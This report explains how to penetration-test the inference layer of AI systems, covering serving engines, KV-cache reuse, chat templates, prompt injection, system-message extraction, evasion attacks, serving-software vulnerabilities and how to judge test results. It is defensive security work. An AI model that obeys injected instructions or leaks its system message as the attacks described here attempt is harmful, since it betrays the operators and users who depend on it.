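# Penetration testing the inference layer of AI models for adversarial input vulnerabilities

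## What the inference layer is and what a penetration test of it looks for

The inference layer of an AI system is the software and trained model that turn a request into an answer. When someone sends a question to a chatbot, or a camera sends a frame to an image classifier, this layer reads the input, runs the model on it and returns the result. A penetration test of the layer is an authorised attempt to make it fail using adversarial inputs, which are inputs or requests the tester builds for that purpose. The failure could be a wrong answer, a crashed server, a large bill for computing time, or damage to another user's answer.

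In this report, the inference layer means the trained model and the software that serves it. The core of that software is the serving engine, which loads the model, schedules requests on the hardware and returns outputs. The layer excludes the application on top, with its document search, tools and user accounts. Engineers have no standard definition of the inference layer, and they use related terms differently. Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, a walk through the code of the open-source engine vLLM, uses "serving layer" for the web software in front of the engine. *Characterizing Performance-Energy Trade-offs of Large Language Models in Multi-Request Workflows* (2026) uses the same term for everything between an application and the low-level code on the graphics processors (GPUs), including vLLM itself. Large deployments also add routing software above the engines, which *From Inference Engine to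 Inference Control Plane* (2026) treats as a separate layer.

Research on adversarial inputs to neural networks began to grow quickly in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that image classifiers could mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. That work targeted a model on its own. Language models later became so expensive to run that operators began to share each copy among many users, and *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) gives cost as the reason inference servers are necessary. Inference engines became more complex as a result. *LLM-Emu* (2026) traces the main scheduling technique to Orca and a widely copied way of managing memory to vLLM. Sharing also gave attackers a new target, because one customer's request now runs beside another's.

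### The path of one request

Suppose a user photographs a restaurant bill and asks a chatbot for the total. The details below mostly describe vLLM, and most of those come from Gordic's reading of its code in August 2025. Other engines differ in detail, but *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) finds broadly the same parts across them: a request parser, a job manager, a model loader and a resource manager.

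The request arrives over HTTP at the engine's interface. It contains a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content, and settings such as the maximum length of the answer. The photograph is included as data or as a link. If it is a link, the server fetches the file itself, which should interest a tester. *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026) notes that operators can restrict vLLM to a list of permitted addresses, but that vLLM does not run itself in an operating-system sandbox.

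A language model continues a single sequence of tokens, the units of text it reads. A rule known as the chat template therefore joins the messages of a conversation into one sequence, adding control tokens, which are reserved for marking structure such as the start of the user's turn. The model receives the roles in a conversation only as tokens in that same sequence. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two chat models that share a base model but use different markers, and warns that using the wrong ones makes a model drastically worse. The template usually ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may go on writing the user's message instead of replying.

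The tokenizer is the program that cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the model's fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.

Meanwhile the image decoder unpacks the compressed file into a grid of pixels, and other code resizes or crops the grid to dimensions the model accepts, so the model never receives the original file. Part of the model will later convert the pixels into numerical vectors. The prompt needs a placeholder token for each vector, so the software replaces the photograph's single placeholder with that many, as vLLM's *Multi-Modal Data Processing* explains. A mismatch between the number of placeholders and the number of images can raise an error. vLLM also accepts prompts that the client has already tokenized, in which case its own code has to make the placeholders match the images.

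In vLLM, the process that receives the request tokenizes the text and loads the image, then passes the work to the engine core, vLLM's name for the process that runs the scheduling loop. The scheduler puts the request in a waiting queue, and the GPU converts the image's pixels into vectors only after the request is scheduled. GPUs are efficient only when they work on many requests at once, so the engine processes several users' requests together, which is called batching. Older systems assembled a batch and ran it until every request in it had finished. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes continuous batching, in which a finished request leaves at the end of a step and a waiting one can join at the next. vLLM's scheduler has a fixed token budget for each step and serves requests that are already producing an answer before it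 admits new ones.

Once admitted, the request goes through prefill, a pass of the model over all the tokens of the prompt. At every layer the model computes two sets of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which later tokens will consult. The engine stores them in the KV cache so that it need not compute them again. vLLM divides this memory into blocks of 16 tokens by default, and Gordic gives the size of one block in one layer as

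2 × 16 × (key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number),

where the 2 stands for key and value. Take a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and two-byte numbers. A block then needs 64 KiB per layer, or 2 MiB over all layers, which comes to 128 KiB per token. If the photograph of the bill turned into 1,000 tokens, it would hold about 125 MiB of GPU memory until the answer was finished. When the blocks run out, the engine either makes new requests wait or evicts a running one and recomputes it later.

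Two optimisations in this step matter for security. First, many prompts open with the same system message, so vLLM by default reuses blocks from an earlier request whose opening tokens match. It recognises a match by a hash, a short fingerprint of the block's tokens and of the block before it. The hash can also include a fingerprint of the image, or a "salt" that confines reuse to requests with the same salt. Second, the engine joins all the sequences in the batch into one long sequence for the pass, and uses position numbers and masks to stop each request from drawing on its neighbours' tokens. Separation between users therefore depends on one shared program handling the hashes, positions and masks correctly.

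At the end of prefill the model has a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The engine converts the scores into probabilities,

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that concentrates the choice on the top-scoring tokens when it is low and spreads it when it is high. The engine picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on that token alone, since the cache holds the rest. Some interfaces also return the log-probability, log *p*ᵢ, of each token. The loop ends when the model produces its end-of-text token, the output reaches its length limit or a stop phrase appears. Along the way the engine turns the token numbers back into text, and the user reads the total.

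An image classifier's server decodes and resizes the picture, runs the model once and returns a label, often with a confidence score. It has no chat template or token-by-token loop, but it may also batch requests from different users.

### What makes the work a penetration test

*Penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several definitions. One describes a test in which assessors, working under specific constraints, try to defeat a system's security features. Another adds that assessors often carry out real attacks on real systems with the tools attackers use, and look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one. The parties agree on the constraints before the test starts, in a document called the rules of engagement (NIST, 2008). For a live inference service, these rules must cover tests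 for effects on other users' requests, because any such effects would fall on paying customers, which would not happen on an isolated test machine.

The tester gives the client a demonstration of the failure, consisting of the input, the settings used with it and a record of what happened, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. A benchmark evaluation instead produces a score on a fixed set of tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, recommends such evaluations as a common tool where time or expertise is short, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective. They fall short in security, for example, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. A model that answers 99 per cent of 10,000 prepared questions correctly may still fail on the one input that an attacker has spent a week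 constructing.

Red teaming is much closer to penetration testing. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, describes red-team testing as adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities, which also loosely describes a penetration test. Many people use the terms interchangeably. Where they differ, it is mostly in what they target. AI red teams tend to probe the model's behaviour and safeguards, whereas a penetration test of the inference layer also covers the image decoder, the scheduler and the cache.

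### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

A tester has to decide which attacker to imitate. The usual vocabulary comes from Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy that NIST publishes as AI 100-2 E2025. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal:

- **Availability:** to keep other people from getting timely use of the system.
- **Integrity:** to make the system perform against its purpose and produce what the attacker wants.
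- **Privacy:** to extract restricted information, whether about the training data, the model or material the model has access to.
- **Misuse:** to get around the restrictions that the owner has placed on a generative model's outputs.

An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker has access only to the interface. Real attackers on a hosted model are usually closer to black-box, but Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box analysis as a test against the worst case. Open-source engines allow a mix of the two, because an outsider who knows nothing about a company's private model may still be able to read all the code that serves it.

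Attackers also differ in their access to the model, even when they can only query it. Some interfaces return only text, while others let the client adjust the temperature or the scores of individual tokens and return log-probabilities, which gives an attacker far more information and control. An attacker with no account may still control a web page or document that the model will later read. Others can alter the model itself, through a fine-tuning service or because its weights are public. The taxonomy also includes control over training data, but such an attack begins long before the model receives any requests. Testers who want to cite the taxonomy's attack identifiers in their findings should check them first, because NIST's page for Vassilev and colleagues has listed an error on page x, part of the index of identifiers, since June 2025.

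### Four kinds of failure, and two kinds of cause

The most familiar failure is a wrong or forbidden output. A classifier gives the wrong label, or a language model complies with a request its developer trained it to refuse. In the first case the attacker wants to compromise the integrity of the output, and in the second to misuse the model.

A tester also looks for differences between what was checked and what the model receives. A filter may inspect a photograph at full size while the model receives a reduced copy, or inspect the user's text before the template and tokenizer process it. Content can get past the check wherever the two versions differ. Such a gap is harmless on its own, but it makes other failures possible.

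Testers also look for attacks on availability, in which an input crashes the process or keeps the hardware busy for far longer than its size would suggest. Query access is enough for the second kind of attack.

The remaining kind is an effect on another user's request. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set the standard that a request's output should depend only on its own prompt and on whatever sharing the operator has deliberately configured. A breach can serve any of the first three goals, because the other user's data may leak, the answer may change or the request may stall. They assume the attacker is an ordinary client who sends nothing malformed. A tester who watches only for crashes would miss much of this. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which more than 35 per cent of bugs in serving systems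 had symptoms other than crashes.

Any of these failures can come from the software or from the model, and the cause determines who can repair it. A software fault comes from the serving code or its configuration, and changing the code or the settings can remove it. Zhao and colleagues found one in which a request picked up stale KV-cache entries from another user's request and returned a wrong value copied from it. A model weakness comes from what the model learned. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, small changes to an image make a vision model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, even though nothing is wrong with the code. Developers can make this error rarer by retraining the model, but no patch removes it. The NIST taxonomy concentrates on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the hosting platform to traditional cybersecurity,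 so it describes model weaknesses much better than software faults.

Errors caused by the serving software can look identical to the model's own errors from the outside. Brachfeld (2026), reporting on the same research for the University of Maryland, notes that when serving software corrupts an answer, users often assume that the model is hallucinating. A sensible early check is to resend the request on an idle server with random token sampling turned off. If the wrong answer disappears, the serving software may be at fault, but one correct repeat is weak evidence because small numerical differences between batches can also change an answer.

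Some findings have causes in both the software and the model. Suppose the software converts text that a user typed into a genuine control token, and the model then treats what follows as an instruction from the operator. A code change can stop the conversion, but the model may still obey ordinary text that resembles the token, which the code change would not fix.

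## How this differs from testing the surrounding application

A company that uses a language model usually builds an application around it. A test of that application covers the login, the permissions, the documents it retrieves, the tools the model can call and the code that handles the model's outputs. Many of the faults there also occur in other software. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) describes a flaw that attackers were already exploiting in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an organisation's requests on to different model providers. Two functions for trying out a new tool server ran commands supplied by the caller on the gateway's own machine. LiteLLM checked that the caller had a valid key but not what role the caller had, so any low-privilege user could run commands there without involving a model.

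A tester needs one ordinary account to find that flaw. In general, application testers want accounts with different roles, preferably at two customer organisations, and a way to plant documents where the application will retrieve them. An inference-layer tester can often do without these, but needs to send token numbers directly to the engine, read log-probabilities and server logs, and run a separate copy of the service with production settings and a load that the tester controls.

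The two kinds of test also differ in how clearly a tester can define failure. LiteLLM broke a clear rule that only administrators may run that function. Under OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from an open project on AI security, a document search fails the test if it returns text the user has no right to see, even if the model then does not use the text. Serving software also has some strict rules, such as that one user's data must never reach another. A language model's answers are harder to judge. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by a penetration testing manager at a security firm, contrasts a discount function, which must return 10 when given 100, with a request to summarise meeting notes, which has many acceptable answers. A tester can only set limits on the summary, such as that it must not reveal the system message. Classifiers are easier to judge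 because a label is usually either right or wrong.

The LiteLLM request works every time on an unpatched gateway, but a language model that samples its tokens may reveal its system message in one run and refuse in the next. OWASP AI Exchange therefore asks testers of AI agents to report how often an attack works instead of a single pass or fail. A fixed random seed and a temperature of zero make repeated runs more alike. Some faults in serving software are harder to reproduce than a model's errors because they appear only when another user's request arrives at the right moment.

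LiteLLM's developers fixed the flaw by adding a role check, and each organisation then had to upgrade. Application developers can usually fix their own code in the same way, but they have to report engine faults to the engine's maintainers or whoever runs the server, and model weaknesses to the model's developer. A company that rents access to a model may have to wait for its provider to fix either kind of problem.

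### Where OWASP's catalogue places the tests

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published version 1 of its *AI Testing Guide* in November 2025. The guide groups its 32 tests into four layers, which the training company Practical DevSecOps links to Google's Secure AI Framework.

| Layer | Tests | Examples | Entries an inference-layer test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application (APP) | 14 | Prompt injection, unsafe outputs, limits on agents, users' over-reliance on AI | APP-01, prompt injection; APP-09, model extraction |
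| Model (MOD) | 7 | Evasion, poisoned training sets, goal alignment | MOD-01, evasion; MOD-04, membership inference |
| Infrastructure (INF) | 6 | Supply-chain tampering, resource exhaustion, plugin boundaries | INF-02, resource exhaustion |
| Data (DAT) | 5 | Exposure of training data, dataset diversity, consent | Possibly DAT-02, runtime exfiltration |

Evasion means changing an input so that the model gets it wrong, as with the altered stop sign. Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model enough queries to train a copy of it. OWASP puts extraction in the application layer even though the attacker is copying the model, perhaps because the queries arrive through the application. OWASP also puts its tests for bias, toxic output and hallucinations in that layer, though their results depend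 heavily on the model.

An inference-layer test therefore takes entries from at least three of the four layers and also needs checks that the catalogue does not name. None of the 32 titles mentions the tokenizer, the chat template, batching or the KV cache, so a tester who planned from the titles alone could easily forget to check whether one user's request can change another's answer. The identifiers are useful for labelling findings, but the test plan should follow the components a request passes through.

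### The disputed case of prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker uses text to make a model follow instructions that its operator did not intend. The attacker may type the text directly or hide it in a web page or document that the application will retrieve. Valid reports of prompt injection grew by 540 per cent in 2025, according to figures NVISO cites from HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding vulnerabilities. Some of that growth may come from more people looking for it.

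OWASP's projects classify adversarial input testing in different ways. The *AI Testing Guide* places it in the application layer. The OWASP AI Exchange's scheme for penetration tests of agents lists it under the model's reasoning, separate from tools and infrastructure.

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an analysis for the security firm NCC Group, attributes prompt injection to the lack of separation between data and code in current models. This is a reason to treat prompt injection as a model weakness. NVISO similarly notes that the model reads the operator's instructions and a stranger's web page as a single token sequence, and nothing enforces a difference in privilege between them. Any application built on the model inherits this weakness, and its developers cannot remove it by changing their own code. NVISO also reports that OpenAI's head of security thinks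 the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

People who treat prompt injection as an application problem can accept all of this and still argue that the application determines how much harm follows. nccdavid recommends treating a language model as a potential attacker and denying it anything an attacker should not have. If a system message contains a password and a user gets the model to repeat it, the developer's mistake was to put the password there.

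A flaw in LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, supports this view. *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability Exposes Secrets via Serialization Injection* (The Hacker News, 2025) explains that LangChain used a special key to mark its own stored objects but did not neutralise that key when it appeared in outside data. An attacker could use prompt injection to put the key into certain fields of a model's response. When LangChain later saved and reloaded the response, it treated the attacker's data as a trusted object, which could expose secrets such as passwords held in the server's settings. The developers restricted which objects LangChain would load and turned off the automatic loading of secrets. The patch stopped manipulated responses from exposing secrets in this way, but it did not make the model harder to manipulate.

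However, restrictions in the application do not always contain the problem. nccdavid describes a service that asks a model whether a joke is funny and shows the user only the verdict. An attacker can still gradually recover the model's hidden instructions from a long series of these one-word verdicts.

A finding is most useful when reported in two parts. The inference-layer test measures the injection rate, which is how often the model follows instructions placed where it should find only data. The application test shows what the model can do after following them. Two assistants could have the same injection rate, but if one can only display text and the other can issue refunds, the second is far more dangerous. Reporting the parts separately also gives each developer something to act on. The model's developer can try to lower the rate, and the application's developer can require a person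 to approve refunds.

### Testing with or without the filters

Ideally, a tester would measure how often a model follows injected instructions by sending them straight to the model. For prompt injection, however, OWASP AI Exchange advises testing through the system's interface, with the same filters, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, so that the test measures the risk of the system people actually use. An attack that the filter reliably stops may do no harm, and even a successful attack may be tolerable if it sets off an alarm and staff respond quickly enough.

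When the application's filter blocks a request, the tester learns nothing about how the model would have responded. Suppose a tester makes 100 injection attempts against the model alone and 40 succeed, then sends the same 100 through the production interface and 2 succeed. The production result better reflects the operator's present risk from those inputs. But the other 38 would have succeeded without the filter, which matters to anyone who plans to replace the filter or use the model elsewhere. If only 2 had succeeded against the model alone, 2 successes in production would be no evidence that the filter was helping.

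Attackers also adapt to filters. OWASP AI Exchange recommends rewording and re-encoding the attack inputs, which it describes as in effect an evasion test of the detection mechanisms. A tester who knows which inputs defeat the model when no filter is present can concentrate on getting those past the filter. The filter may also not cover every path to the model, for instance if it screens what users type but not the documents the application retrieves.

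OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing some components in isolation. For tools, it recommends sending crafted calls directly to the access controls, without the model. For document search, it recommends querying the index with different users' credentials, and confirming that a planted document comes up in a search before testing whether the model obeys it. The same reasoning supports testing the model separately. Testers should use results from the production interface to judge how serious a finding is, and direct tests to find its cause.

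### Finding the layer at fault

Suppose a shop runs its own language model as a support assistant. The shop allows 30 days to return unopened goods and 14 days for opened ones, but the assistant tells a customer she has 30 days to return a kettle she has opened. The error could come from the document search, the template, the model, the filter or the serving engine. To find the source, the tester takes the exact token sequence that the model received from the engine's log and replays it on an isolated copy of the server with random sampling turned off, then adds one component at a time.

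To test the model alone, the tester sends the logged token numbers straight to the engine, bypassing the template and the filter. The model answers "14 days" in all 20 runs, so it can read this sequence correctly.

If the model had answered "30 days", the next step would have been to turn the tokens back into text and read it. An out-of-date policy in the text would suggest a fault in the application's document search, since the model would have accurately repeated what it was given. Missing or misplaced role markers would suggest a fault in the template. If the policy and the markers were both correct, the likely cause would be a weakness in the model.

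The tester now sends the original messages, including the retrieved policy, and lets the server build the token sequence with the template. The sequence matches the log, and the answer is again 14 days. This run mainly checks the log, because the logged sequence was already built with the template. A mismatch could mean that someone had changed the template since the complaint, or that the engine had logged the sequence before a later step altered it.

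The shop's filter screens both questions and answers, so it could have changed a correct answer after the model produced it. With the filter in place, the answer is still 14 days.

The tester repeats the request 200 times while a script sends concurrent questions from invented customers. Six of the replies now say 30 days, and all six come soon after a question about unopened goods. This suggests that the engine is reusing cached results from the wrong request. The tester turns off KV cache reuse and repeats the request another 200 times, with no errors. If the error rate were still 3 per cent and the attempts were independent, the chance of no errors would be 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2 per cent.

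That is strong evidence that reuse matters, but not proof that the cache returned the wrong entries. Turning off reuse also changes the timing of requests and how the engine batches them, which can itself change an answer. The tester should check the engine's records to see which cache blocks the six failed runs used. If those blocks belonged to another request, the fault is in the engine's software. The shop can then keep reuse turned off until the engine is repaired, and its developers do not need to change the assistant.

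### Flaws that need no model input

Serving software can also have flaws that an attacker can exploit without sending the model any input. Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own hardware. MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in how Ollama loaded model files. An attacker could upload a file whose header overstated the file's size. While converting the weights to another format, Ollama read past the end of its buffer and copied whatever was in memory into the new model file, which the attacker could then send to an outside server. The copied data could include passwords for other services, system messages and other users' conversations.

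Ollama did not require a login for these functions. By default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but MITRE notes that many operators open it to the network. The Hacker News reports that the flaw likely affects over 300,000 servers. It scores 9.1 out of 10 on CVSS 3.1, a standard severity scale. Ollama's developers fixed it in version 0.17.1 by comparing the stated size with the actual size before reading.

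LMCache, an add-on that stores KV-cache data for engines such as vLLM, had a different kind of flaw. According to *Lmcache*, a page in vuln.today's vulnerability database, LMCache's distributed mode opened a network socket that accepted messages without authentication. It decoded them with Python's pickle format, which can run code as it loads data, so anyone who could reach the socket could run programs on the server. The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, has a severity score of 9.8, but outsiders can reach the socket only if the operator has configured LMCache to work across several machines.

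Several serving engines have combined an open socket with pickle. *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes this combination in a backup feature of SGLang. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports that the security firm Oligo found the pattern in vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, among others, and traced it to a flaw in Meta's Llama framework. In at least a few cases, developers had copied the code directly from one project to another. A tester who finds the pattern in one component should therefore check the others.

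Ollama and LMCache are part of the serving software, but a conventional infrastructure test is the right way to find flaws like these. The tester checks software versions, open ports, logins and file handling, and doesn't need to write a prompt. However, vuln.today also lists an LMCache flaw, CVE-2026-10813, that no port scan would reveal. LMCache shortened image fingerprints to 16 bits, which allows only 65,536 values, so two different images could share a fingerprint and the cache could return the wrong entries. The rules of engagement should explicitly assign both kinds of work, because application testers and model testers may each assume the other team is checking the server.

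### What a customer of a hosted model can test

A company that rents a model through a provider's interface can test its own application fully, including its permissions, document search, tools and handling of outputs. It can also measure how often the model gives a wrong or forbidden answer with the provider's filters in place, and how long its own requests take and what they cost. If the provider permits it, the company can use two of its own accounts to look for signs that one account's requests affect the other's. It should not test for crashes or overload on the shared service unless the rules of engagement explicitly allow it.

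In the kettle example, a customer like this could usually do only the run with the filter, under whatever load the provider's other customers created. Most of the other runs require access that the provider controls: the exact token sequence, a way around the filter, and an isolated server. The provider can also inspect the weights, the engine's code and settings, and the logs of neighbouring requests. A customer can therefore show that the service gave a wrong answer, but can rarely determine whether the model or the serving software caused it.

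If the model's weights are public, the customer can test a private copy instead of the hosted version. A model weakness found there will probably exist in the hosted version too, if the provider has not altered the weights. Faults in the serving software may not carry over, because the provider may use a different engine, version or configuration. The customer depends on the provider to test its serving software, but can ask which engine version it runs, whether it separates customers' cached data and whether anyone has tested that separation under load.

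## Setting up a test and measuring the results

Much of the work in a penetration test happens before and after the attacks. Beforehand, the tester gets permission, records exactly what is running and finds out how the system behaves when nobody is attacking it. Afterwards, the tester has to show that a failure was real and estimate how often it would recur. Suppose the shop from the earlier example wants to know how often a customer could make its support assistant reveal its system message, and whether a customer could take the service down.

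### Permission and limits

The shop must authorise the test in writing, and so must any other company whose hardware or model the test will touch. Harguess and Ward (2025) say in *Offensive Security for AI Systems* that the rules of engagement should keep the test from corrupting a production model or exposing users' data. For an inference server, the rules should also cap the request rate and total spending, since a request that makes a model write a very long reply costs money even if nothing breaks. They should name someone the tester can phone at any time during the test and cover what to do if another customer's text appears in a reply. A sensible instruction is to stop, keep only as much of the text as the proof needs and tell the owner at once.

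Testers usually work on a staging system or a replica, as Harguess and Ward note. Availability tests need a separate copy because a request that stalls the engine delays every customer in the batch, and one that crashes it loses every unfinished answer and the KV cache. A separate copy also makes measurements clearer, since on a shared server the tester cannot easily tell whether the attack or other traffic slowed a reply. The copy needs its own cache storage and load balancer, or the attack may still reach production. It also needs the same type and amount of GPU memory as production, because a copy with less memory will run out of cache blocks sooner and make an attack look worse than it is.

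Next, the tester and the shop agree on which attacker to imitate and how much effort that attacker can make. For the assistant, the attacker could be an ordinary customer with one account, no access to the weights and 100 attempts before anyone notices. OWASP AI Exchange shows why effort matters, using a system that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The attacker cannot obtain the model but has machine learning experience, several days and a set of photographs of horses whose ages are known. The tester therefore trains a substitute model on those photographs and uses it to find inputs that also fool the real one. A tester imitating a casual user would probably have missed those inputs and passed the system.

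For a classifier, the parties should also agree how far an altered input may differ from the original, for instance by setting the largest permitted change to any pixel. The limit should reflect how images reach the model. If they come straight from a low-resolution camera, an attacker has little chance of making small, precise changes.

### Recording the configuration

Harguess and Ward recommend an inventory of every component, which they call an AI bill of materials. The inventory can expose a problem before any attack, such as an old library with known flaws. For the inference layer, it should include the model's version, a hash of its weights, the numerical precision, the engine's version, and the type and number of GPUs. It should also include the chat template, the tokenizer, the default sampling settings, and any enabled optional features, such as KV cache reuse.

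Numerical precision is easy to overlook. Developers often publish a model with 16-bit weights, which operators then compress to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Rounding slightly changes token scores, which matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Between 8 and 16, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can store only multiples of 0.0625, so scores of 10.02 and 10.01 would both become 10. If one of those tokens begins a refusal and the other begins an answer, rounding could decide whether an attack works.

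*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can significantly change a model's answers. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because a tiny early difference can change the rest of the working. Inference engines can also cause differences, for example by using another default temperature or a slightly different template.

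An attack's success or failure on a downloaded 16-bit copy of the model is provisional until the tester has tried the attack on the configuration that customers use, where the result may differ.

### From baseline to evidence

Before attacking, the tester sends ordinary requests to record the normal range of response times and memory use, and how often the filter blocks harmless questions. For the assistant, these requests could be past customer questions with the names removed. They also test the oracle, which is the rule for deciding whether a run has shown a failure. If the oracle reports a leaked system message after a question about delivery times, the tester needs to fix the oracle before attacking. OWASP AI Exchange also advises checking that safeguards work under normal conditions, because otherwise a tester cannot tell a safeguard that never worked from one that an attack defeated.

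The tester should choose the prompts, the number of attempts and the oracle before the main run. A tester who stops as soon as an attack works will tend to overstate its success rate. Each attempt should start a new conversation so that earlier replies cannot influence it. OWASP AI Exchange recommends running single-message attacks and longer conversations separately, because a model that refuses on the first turn may comply by the tenth.

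The tester then needs to confirm any success, particularly after trying many prompts. Suppose the tester tries 100 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a 5 per cent chance of working on each attempt. The chance that at least one prompt will succeed three or more times, and so look like a much stronger attack, is about 69 per cent. To check, the tester runs the best prompt another 200 times and counts only the new runs. For a crash, the tester restarts the server and tries to trigger the crash again, ideally with the smallest input that still causes it.

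The evidence for each finding includes the exact token sequence, the configuration, the random seed, the time, the reply and the server's logs. It also includes the failed attempts, which are needed to calculate the success rate. Anyone who later checks a repair will need the same record.

Harguess and Ward also expect testers to demonstrate the impact of a finding, for example by showing that altered images cut an object detector's accuracy from 90 to 40 per cent. Many results are less clear. If an attack lowers a model's accuracy by only 10 per cent, the tester has to judge whether the drop matters for the way people use the system.

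### Test oracles

Different failures need different oracles, and all of them make mistakes.

| Oracle | Typical use | Common false alarm | Common miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A wrong label, or a secret string in a reply | The user typed the string and the model quoted it | The model translates or paraphrases the secret |
| Classifier or language model as judge | Compliance with a forbidden request | A refusal that repeats the request | A partial or indirect answer |
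| Latency threshold | Requests that tie up the hardware | A long answer to a reasonable question | Many requests that each stay just under the threshold |
| Process crash | Malformed or extreme inputs | A restart for unrelated maintenance | An automatic restart between two checks |
| Comparison with a clean replay | Effects of one request on another | Small numerical differences | A fault that also affects the replay |

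Exact match works well for the assistant if the tester first puts a random string into the system message of the test copy. A reply that contains the string has almost certainly leaked part of the message. Looser patterns produce more false positives. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of asking for someone's phone number and searching the reply for any series of digits. On a shop's assistant, that search would also flag order numbers.

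In a clean replay, the tester repeats the suspicious request alone on a freshly started server. GRIEF, a tool that tests serving engines with large numbers of generated requests, automates this kind of confirmation.

A language model can judge replies that no fixed pattern would catch, but its judgement can change the result of the whole test. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *When Scanners Lie* using garak, an open-source scanner that sends test prompts to a language model and scores the replies. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models at temperature zero and collected about 23,000 prompt-reply pairs. They scored each reply twice, once with garak's own detectors, most of which follow fixed rules such as searching for a phrase, and once with a language model, Grok-4.1, which was given a general description of what counts as success.

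The two sets of scores differed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six. For prompts that tried to make a model support a false claim, they differed on 97 per cent of replies. Since the replies were the same, the differences came entirely from the scoring.

To estimate which scores were better, Erez and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 categories. Grok-4.1 agreed with these labels 89 per cent of the time, and garak's detectors agreed with them 72 per cent of the time. Two language models may make the same mistakes, so this comparison may overstate Grok-4.1's accuracy. However, GPT-5.2 agreed with a human on 93 per cent of a sample of 200 replies, although the only human annotator was the paper's first author. In that sample, GPT-5.2 reported ten successes that the human rejected and missed four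 that the human accepted. Several of the ten rejected replies contained only a partial decoding of an encoded text.

Accuracy peaked when Erez and colleagues replaced 17 of Garak's rule-based detectors with a language model, rather than all of them. Garak's own detectors were more accurate in four of the 22 categories. A fixed rule is also cheaper and produces the same result every time.

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort the measured rate of a rare failure. Suppose 1.5 per cent of the assistant's replies reveal its system message, and a judge catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag about 6.3 per cent of all replies, four times the true rate, and nearly four in five of the flagged replies would be harmless. A person should therefore read every flagged reply if there are few enough, and a random sample of the unflagged ones to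 look for leaks the judge missed.

Garak's developers measure their detectors by precision, the share of flagged replies that are real failures, and recall, the share of real failures that the detector flags. Their *Detector Quality Metrics* explains both measures and notes that some detectors have no scores yet. A detector with good precision may have lower precision in a new test, because precision falls when real failures are rarer. In the assistant example, precision would be only about 22 per cent.

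### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

On a shared server, the same request often produces different answers even at temperature zero, where the engine always picks the top-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of this variation to changes in batch size.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding discards the 0.1. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A model's scores come from long sums that the GPU divides among its cores. With a large batch, each core can do a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts. This changes the order of the additions,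 which can slightly change the scores and occasionally the highest-scoring token.

A user who repeats a request can get different results because the number of other requests on the server keeps changing, which can change the order of additions. The order can also change when the engine takes part of a prompt from the KV cache or processes a long prompt in pieces. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish their work. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation for language models, pointing out that a GPU gives identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times. The whole server is also repeatable if every user's requests are the same as before.

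To measure the effect, the lab asked the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced some of the programs that run on the GPU with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

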